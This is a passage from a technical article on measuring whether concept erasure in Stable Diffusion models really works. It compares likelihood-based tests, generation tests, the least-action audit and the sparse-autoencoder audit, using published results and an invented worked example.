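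An edit could therefore make a concept much rarer in the output while hardly changing the NLL of its photographs, as happened with the T-shirt in Alberti and colleagues' experiment. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but assigns very low likelihood to new ones.

### Training images and held-out images

A model may also have a low loss on a photograph because it trained on that photograph. Membership inference attacks rely on this. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that an attack using the loss at low noise could identify 100% of the training images with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, although the attack became harder as the training set grew.

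Those conditions are unusually favourable. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) points out that earlier evaluations often used small models that had trained on each image hundreds of times. Others compared training images with images from a different source. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, the training images came from the LAION web collection and the comparison images usually came from COCO.

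They tested three loss-based attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then replaced the COCO images with LAION images that the model had not trained on. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random non-training image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Comparison images | AUC of the three attacks |
|---|---|
| COCO | 0.59 to 0.76 |
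| LAION, not used in training | 0.51 to 0.54 |

An ordinary image classifier that had no access to the diffusion model did better than all three attacks on the COCO comparison. It flagged 90% of the training images and 12% of the others. The attacks were probably detecting differences between the two collections.

The same mistake could easily happen in a test of erasure. If the church photographs come from a photo-sharing site and the comparison photographs from COCO, the difference in loss may reflect cropping, resolution or file compression, so both sets should come from the same source.

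For the original Stable Diffusion, then, a single photograph's presence in the training data may lower its loss very little. The drop is probably larger for a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few hundred pictures, as in the experiments with painters' styles. A test of erasure averages over many photographs, so it can also detect small drops. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) finds that its attack becomes more accurate when it pools evidence from a larger set of images.

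Held-out images are suitable for testing whether a model can handle a concept, such as churches, in general. With enough training data, the density a model learns depends little on the particular images in its training set. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on non-overlapping parts of a dataset and found that they learned nearly the same density once the parts were large enough. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* likewise finds that the estimated log-probabilities don't depend on the choice of training images.

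The tester should also exclude any photographs used for the edit, because a raised loss on them may not extend to other pictures of the concept. For a model trained on billions of web images, photographs taken after its makers collected the training data are the safest choice.

### When a high loss doesn't mean lost knowledge

An edit that changes only the effect of the prompt can raise the loss under the concept's name without removing the network's ability to denoise pictures of the concept. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods by using textual inversion and an adversarial attack on the prompt to search for inputs that would bring an erased concept back. Both searches worked well against UCE and ESD-x, but much less well against gradient ascent, the task vector method and STEREO. For UCE and ESD-x, a higher loss under the name would therefore be weak evidence that the concept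 is gone. ESD can also push the loss under the name above the loss with an empty prompt, because its training target reverses the name's effect.

General damage can also raise the loss. Suppose an edit shifts every number in the noise prediction by 3% of the noise's standard deviation, in a way unrelated to churches. The shift might be invisible in the generated pictures, but it raises the squared error by about 0.001 per number, or 16 over the whole latent. If that happens over a range of 10 in $\lambda$, the log of the signal-to-noise ratio, the bound on the NLL rises by about 80 nats, nearly three times the 28 nats that an exact ESD edit added in the earlier toy world.

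### Which controls to include

Each control tests a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The unedited model, on the same photographs | The photographs are easy or hard for any model |
| A retain-only model, where one exists | A model can denoise the concept without having trained on it |
| Photographs of a neighbouring concept, such as castles | The edit affected buildings in general |
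| Photographs of an unrelated concept, such as bicycles | The edit damaged the whole network |
| An empty prompt | The edit changed only the effect of the name |
| Separate results for each range of noise | An average hides a change at high noise, or damage at low noise dominates it |
| The same noise arrays for every model | The difference comes from the random draws |
| A confidence interval across photographs | The result depends on which photographs the tester happened to choose |

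A network learns some of what it uses for churches from the neighbouring concept, castles, and vice versa, so even a retain-only model may do slightly worse on castles. Subtracting the change on castles from the change on churches may therefore hide some real forgetting of churches, so the tester should report both changes alongside the difference.

Retain-only models don't exist for most concepts in Stable Diffusion. One workaround is to teach the model an invented concept, such as a made-up kind of animal, and then erase it. The model before this training can serve as the reference. This tests whether a method can remove a recently learned concept, which may be easier than removing one from the model's original training, such as churches.

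### A worked example

Suppose a tester scores three edited models on held-out photographs at high noise ($\bar\alpha$ between 0.005 and 0.02), using the same noise for every model. The losses in this invented table are totals over the whole latent.

| Photographs and prompt | Unedited | Retain-only | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches, "a church" | 97.0 | 106.0 | 127.0 | 109.0 | 105.8 |
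| Churches, empty prompt | 100.0 | 106.0 | 130.0 | 100.1 | 105.8 |
| Castles, empty prompt | 105.0 | 105.2 | 135.0 | 105.1 | 105.3 |
| Bicycles, empty prompt | 90.0 | 90.0 | 119.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

The first row gives the raw increase in loss on churches, which is 30.0 with edit A, 12.0 with edit B and 8.8 with edit C. A tester who looked only at this row would conclude that A erased churches most thoroughly and C least.

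The other rows reverse that conclusion. Edit A also raises the loss by 30.0 on castles and 29.0 on bicycles, so it has damaged the network and its effect is not specific to churches. Edit B's increase is four times the original gap of 3.0 between the two prompts, as an exact ESD edit would produce, but it almost disappears with an empty prompt. Only edit C makes church photographs specifically harder to denoise when no prompt mentions a church.

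The rise on churches with an empty prompt minus the rise on castles is 5.8 for the retain-only model, 0.0 for edits A and B, and 5.5 for edit C. Edit C therefore removed about 95% of the advantage that training on churches gave the original model at this noise level.

The uncertainty depends on how much these changes vary between photographs. Suppose the tester used 100 photographs of churches and 100 of castles, and the change in loss has a standard deviation of 4 for edit C and 10 for edit A. The 95% confidence intervals are then 5.5 ± 1.1 for C and 0.0 ± 2.8 for A. C's interval contains the retain-only model's 5.8 and excludes zero, while A's contains zero and excludes 5.8.

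This comparison works only because every model scored the same photographs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 30 across photographs and each model gets its own 100 church photographs, the interval for the difference between two models is about ±8, wide enough to hide the whole effect.

Averaging over noise levels could also hide it. Suppose edits B and C change the loss only in the noisiest eighth of the steps, by the amounts in the first row. Each would then raise the average loss per latent number over all steps by only about 0.0001.

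The controls show that edit A did general damage, but a network too damaged to denoise anything would also have lost the ability to denoise churches. One way to investigate is to fine-tune A briefly on photographs without churches and score it again. If the loss on churches falls back to about 100, as it does on the other subjects, the network probably still had what it needed to denoise churches. If it stops near the retain-only model's 106, the edit probably removed something specific to churches that the general damage had hidden.

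## Do likelihood tests and generation tests agree?

Likelihood tests and generation tests often disagree because they measure different quantities. A likelihood test scores the density the model assigns to one image at a time. A generation test estimates the probability that the model, given certain prompts, produces any image that shows the concept. That probability is the density added up over all such images, so it depends on how many there are as well as how likely each one is.

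### Density at an image and probability of a concept

Suppose again that an image is a single number. A model spreads 99% of its outputs evenly between 0 and 99, where the density is 0.01. It spreads the other 1% evenly over a strip only 0.001 wide, where the density is 10. If the strip contains the churches, each church has 1,000 times the density of any other image, but the model generates a church only once in 100 tries because the strip is so narrow.

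A high likelihood for a church photograph therefore doesn't mean that the model often generates churches. Comparing the same concept before and after an edit is safer, since the set of church pictures stays the same. Let $E$ be that set. Then

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(E)}{P_{\text{original}}(E)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over the church pictures that the original model generates. Taking logarithms, as in the derivation of the ELBO, gives

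$$\log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(E)}{P_{\text{edited}}(E)}\;\le\;\text{average rise in NLL}$$

If the average NLL rises by 2 nats, the edited model must still generate churches at least $e^{-2}$ (14%) as often as before. A rise of 10 nats would be tiny in bits per dimension, but the model could then generate churches up to 22,000 times less often.

A large rise in NLL doesn't guarantee that a model generates the erased concept less often. Suppose the original model generates ten kinds of church, each 1% of the time. An edit makes nine of them $e^{100}$ times less likely and the tenth ten times more likely. The average NLL of church images rises by about 90 nats, but the model still generates a church 10% of the time.

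The inequality also requires the likelihood and the images to come from the same prompt and sampler. But users see guided images, and testers usually score photographs instead of the original model's pictures. In practice, the inequality can guide what we infer from one kind of test about the other, but it can't convert one result into the other.

Likelihood tests and generation tests sometimes disagree. The T-shirt that Alberti and colleagues removed became far rarer in the samples, but its NLL barely rose. ESD's FADE score got worse even though the model stopped producing Monet's style. Rusanovsky and colleagues found fairly ordinary starting noise for erased concepts. No study of text-to-image models seems to have measured both the likelihood of held-out concept images and how often the model generates the concept across a range of erasure methods.

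### Seven methods under several generation tests

Lu and colleagues come close to connecting likelihood tests with generation tests, because they define destruction as a drop in the concept's unconditional likelihood. The obvious way to distinguish destruction from avoidance would be to compare the negative log-likelihood of held-out concept images under the original and edited models, using an empty prompt.

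Neither the published abstract nor Lu and colleagues' project page for the final version lists such a measurement. All the probes they describe make the edited model generate images, which a classifier or CLIP then scores. The labels "avoidance" and "destruction" are therefore inferences from how the edited models behave.

The table gives Lu and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over ten objects and three artistic styles. RECE, the only new method, repeats a UCE-style edit on inputs that still bring the concept back. The figures are the percentages of images in which a classifier detected the concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on concepts the edit should have left alone.

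| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned prompt | Adversarial prompt | Half-formed image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
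| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

A learned prompt contains a made-up word fitted to pictures of the concept, and an adversarial prompt comes from a search for wording that defeats the edit. The half-formed image comes from running the original model for the first tenth of the sampling steps, and the edited model then finishes the picture. Added noise means extra randomness during sampling.

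All seven methods pass with ordinary prompts, but the learned prompt recovers erased concepts at rates from 0.6% for gradient ascent to 71.2% for UCE. It also reverses some of the rankings. ESD-u looks slightly more thorough than the task vector method under ordinary prompts (1.0% against 2.2%), but the learned prompt recovers concepts from ESD-u five times as often as from the task vector method.

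Methods that resist recovery better tend to do more damage to unrelated concepts. Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between recovery by learned prompt and accuracy on unrelated concepts is 0.93. The original model's pictures of the tested concepts score about 78%, while gradient ascent scores 52.2% on unrelated concepts, a loss of about a third. This general damage could explain part of gradient ascent's resistance to recovery, but it can't easily explain all of it, because accuracy on the erased concepts fell to almost nothing.

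These results broadly fit the earlier predictions about denoising loss. If those predictions are right, a likelihood test with an empty prompt would rank UCE and ESD-x at one end and gradient ascent at the other, as the learned prompt does. Its results would differ from those of the ordinary check, which all of them pass.

#### What the visual probes add

When the original model runs the first fifth of the steps instead of the first tenth before the edited model takes over, the rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO and from 42.7% to 62.1% for UCE, but reaches only 3.2% for gradient ascent. An edit that acts mainly at high noise would produce this pattern, because the original model has already run the noisiest steps. If the edits work this way, a density-based test at lower noise levels should find little change for UCE. But the partly denoised image also contains information about the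 concept, so a retain-only model might complete some of these images too.

Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of a picture and had each edited model fill the hole. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These figures are weak evidence of what the models know, because the mask covers only about 19% of the picture and the classifier could use the rest. Scoring only the masked area with CLIP is a better test. On that test, STEREO's fillings matched the concept least, scoring 22.7 against 29.5 for the original model. ESD-u, at 23.9, appears to have erased the concept more thoroughly than gradient ascent, at 24.8.

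#### How much does added noise reveal?

In the noise test, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt, with different amounts of added noise, and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the concept. UCE's rate of 21.9% is therefore the share of prompts for which the best of 24 images showed the concept. Repeated tries raise this rate even if the added noise has no effect. If each try independently had UCE's ordinary rate of 4.4%, at least one of the 24 images would show the concept 66% of the time.

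The sampler also matters. The paper's appendix compares the noise test with ordinary random sampling, which adds a standard amount of noise at each step.

| Method | Ordinary random sampler | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| ESD-x | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| UCE | 18.3% | 21.9% |

For UCE, most of the recovery comes from switching from the deterministic sampler to an ordinary random one. The probability-flow likelihood describes the deterministic sampler, so even a perfectly accurate value might not match the generation rate a tester measures with a random sampler.

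The final version of the paper by Lu and colleagues adds a test that guides sampling with a small classifier trained to detect the concept in noisy latents. A third-party summary gives a detection rate of 45.6% for UCE with this classifier and 75.6% when it is combined with added noise, compared with 3.7% and 4.1% for gradient ascent. The classifier adds its own information about the concept, so these rates can't show how much of the concept the edited model kept.

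### The least-action audit

Counting images becomes useless when the concept is very rare. Zhu's least-action audit tries to estimate the probability without waiting for the concept to appear. The quantity it aims at is

$$\mathcal{B}(E)=-\log P(x_0\in E)$$

where $E$ is again the set of images that show the concept. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives 6.9 nats.

Measured by KL divergence, the smallest change to the generation process that makes it always produce the concept is exactly $-\log P(x_0\in E)$. For example, the KL divergence from a fair die to one that always lands on six is $\log 6$, or 1.8 nats, which is the negative log-probability of rolling a six with the fair die.

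Zhu searches for a small alteration by optimisation. The model's weights stay fixed, and the solver adds a push $u_t$ to the noise prediction at each step. It then minimises

$$\frac12\sum_t\|u_t\|^2\,\Delta t+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\tau-h(x_0)\big)$$

The first term is the total amount of pushing. The second penalizes the final image if its detector score $h$ is below the threshold $\tau$. A single detector could accept an image that doesn't really show the concept, so the main version of the audit requires agreement between CLIP and a second detector, which uses the image model DINOv2 to compare the image with typical examples. An unedited model generates the concept from its name without pushing, so the sum of the two terms is close to zero.

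Zhu compared the estimated costs with how often each model produced the concept, across 18 pairs of concept and erasure method, with 1,500 images per model and detectors that the audit had not used. The rank correlation was −0.76, so models with a higher estimated cost tended to produce the concept less often. The table shows the results for nudity, and its last column is calculated from the measured share.

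| Method | Estimated cost (nats) | Images showing nudity | $-\log$ of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | near 0 | 85.5% | 0.16 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their sizes are far off. If the 224.5-nat estimate were accurate, the RECE model would make about one nude image in $10^{97}$, but it made about one in 70. The audit and the detector don't define nudity identically, but that can't explain a gap this large.

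The starting noise probably explains part of this. Zhu uses a deterministic sampler, so all the randomness is in the starting noise, and 1.4% of starting noises lead to nudity without any push. The solver estimates how hard it is to redirect runs from only three starting noises, so it will usually miss that 1.4%. Its estimate is better understood as the difficulty of redirecting a typical run than as a log-probability.

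The search's absolute values are also unreliable. Giving the solver more optimisation steps lowered the value for churches erased with RECE from 240 to 146 nats, and restarting it changed results by 8 to 38 nats. For some models the solver never reached the concept, so the recorded value comes from a failed attempt. In one comparison, this happened for two of three objects erased with RECE. Zhu therefore limits the claims to rankings, which stayed the same when the solver had more steps.

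#### How strong is the ranking?

When two methods were applied to the same concept, the one with the higher cost produced the concept less often in all 18 comparisons. Eleven of these comparisons are less informative because they involve Safe Latent Diffusion, whose cost is near zero. The other 7 compare methods that edit the weights, and the audit ranked the two methods correctly in all of them.

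Zhu fitted a curve from cost to leakage on all but one concept, then ranked the models for the concept left out. The cost ordered 18 of 18 pairs correctly. A much simpler measure, how far the edit moved the cross-attention weights, ordered 18 of 19 correctly, but unlike the audit, it requires the original weights.

Better evidence comes from changing a model and checking whether both test results change. Zhu extended the UCE edit for nudity using images found by the audit and flagged images from ordinary sampling. The share of nude images fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500, and the likelihood test's estimate rose from about zero to 245 nats. Removing the same number of random directions cut the share to 1.4%. Much of the reduction therefore didn't depend on the audit. But for churches erased with RECE, removing random directions raised the share of church images from 7.1% to 8.8%, while removing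 the audit's directions lowered it to 2.1%.

Most of the effort comes at high noise. For churches erased with RECE, removing the pushes in the noisier half of the steps cut the effort from 173 to 5 nats, while removing those in the other half cut it only to 168. This agrees with the earlier derivation that a concept's name matters most before the picture has taken shape. A tester comparing Zhu's measure of effort with denoising losses should therefore use the losses at high noise.

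The audit gives every model the concept's name and uses normal guidance, so it tests for the same event as counting images does. Its agreement with the counts shows that it can rank models by how often that event occurs. It doesn't show that the likelihood of held-out images would agree with either measure, or that the agreement would hold for other prompts. Across 31 erased models, the cost had a correlation of 0.74 with resistance to prompt attacks, but Zhu found that a prompt attack still recovered the concept from some models with a high cost.

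Generation tests can disagree with each other even on ordinary prompts. Zhu found churches in 85.9% of the UCE model's images and garbage trucks in 76.7%, while Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in an average of 4.4% for the same method. Zhu counted a church if it was among the classifier's five most likely labels, whereas Lu and colleagues required the erased concept to be the most likely label. The two studies also edited their models separately, with different settings. Any comparison between a density-based test and a generation test therefore depends on which generation rate is used.

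### Supplying the concept from the original model

In an audit called SAE-Audit, Shi and colleagues instead work with the network's activations, the arrays of numbers that its layers compute while it generates an image. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it only on the original model, so the edit does not affect the dictionary.

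They then run both models on pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They select 30 of the features that respond to "cat" in the original model and respond less after erasure, and combine them into a fixed direction, weighting each by the strength of its response in the original model. They add this direction to the edited model's activations while it generates new scenes. If cats appear more often than with a matched random direction, they count the concept as recovered.

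The main experiment applied six erasure methods to each of 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 suppressed the concept well enough to test.

| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

These counts are generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which layers to alter and counted a combination if either rule worked on the same test scenes. One rule alone recovered 22 of the 67 and the other 37. They call this matrix exploratory, partly because earlier test results had influenced some of its design.

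The direction has to match the erased concept. With the better rule, the classifiers found the erased concept in 40% of images on average, compared with 4% when the direction came from another concept and 2% for random features. In the same comparison, the noise test of Lu and colleagues, limited to one image per test case, recovered the concept in 4% of images. That is far below the rates in their table, which is further reason to think that many of those recoveries came from choosing the best of 24 images.

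Some of the recovered pictures were unconvincing. Some showed cat fur without a cat, and in some bicycle images, repeated frames crowded out the person the prompt had asked for. Shi and colleagues then ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with the method fixed in advance. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, against none of 48 with the random direction. This difference is smaller than the 20-point margin they had required in the main experiment. In a separate sample, human raters judged that 10 of 20 altered images showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, against 1 of 20 for the random direction.

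#### What recovery proves here

The direction that Shi and colleagues supplied carries information about the concept from the original model, and it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They warn that a recovery could mean that the edit had weakened an existing response, that the direction had bypassed a blocked pathway, or that the model had built the concept from the supplied information. They conclude that it is unresolved how much information remains after erasure.

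Injecting the same direction into a retain-only model would help show whether the recovered cats come from the direction or the edited model. If the retain-only model also drew cats, the recoveries would mostly reflect information in the direction. If it drew nothing recognisable, the edited model must have kept something that a model without cats lacks. A direction from one network is meaningful in the other only if they share enough of their training, so a fine-tuned retain-only model would be the practical choice.

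A failure to recover the concept is equally limited evidence. Shi and colleagues say that a negative result applies only to the direction and strength tested. The sparse direction brought back Van Gogh's style in at most 15% of images, while the energy-constrained inversion described earlier succeeded in 46% to 74% of cases, depending on the method. Across styles, a simpler direction, made by averaging the difference in activations without picking features, did better than the sparse one, with an average of 37% against 24%.

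Retraining goes further than adding a direction because it changes the weights. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang examine whether such changes can reverse erasure, which prompt attacks don't test. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that light fine-tuning can bring erased behaviour back. But brief training on church photographs could also teach churches to a model that had never been trained on them, so the useful measurement is how much faster the edited model learns than a retain-only model does.

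### What each test can support

In the table, a "pass" is a result a tester would normally take as successful erasure. The entries assume the tester has also run the unedited model.

| Test | What the tester supplies | What it measures | What a pass supports | What a fail supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | The concept's name | Share of images showing the concept | These prompts rarely produce it | The edit fails in normal use |
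| Learned or adversarial prompt | An input optimised to bring the concept back | The same share | This search found no way to produce it | Some input produces it, though a learned word may carry part of the information |
| Half-formed image | The first steps of a picture from the original model | Share of finished images showing the concept | The edited model doesn't complete the concept | It can complete the concept once the layout exists |
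| Added noise | The concept's name and many tries | Share of prompts with at least one success | Random detours rarely lead to the concept | The concept is within reach of ordinary sampling |
| Least-action audit | The concept's name and two image detectors | Effort needed to steer the model to the concept | The concept is harder to reach than after an edit with a lower cost | The model needs little or no steering |
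| Sparse-autoencoder audit | A direction from the original model | Detection rate compared with a random direction | That direction, at that strength, doesn't work | The edited model can turn the direction into the concept |
| Light fine-tuning | Concept images and further training | How fast the concept returns | The model learns it no faster than a retain-only model | Something useful for the concept remained |
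| Starting noise | Images of the concept | How typical the recovered noise is | The images now need more unusual noise | Little without controls, since inversion can rebuild unfamiliar images |
| Loss or NLL with the concept's name | Held-out concept images and the name | Change after the edit | The name no longer helps the model denoise them | The name still describes them to the model |
| Loss or NLL with an empty prompt | Held-out concept images | Change after the edit, compared with other photographs | The concept's images have become less likely | The edit left their likelihood alone, which may be low or high |
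| Diffusion classifier | Held-out concept images and candidate prompts | How often the concept's name wins | That name no longer picks out the concept | The model can still tell the concept apart, or rules out the other options |
| FADE | A retain-only model and a prompt | Distance between the two models' outputs | The models behave alike for that prompt | They differ, for reasons the score doesn't identify |
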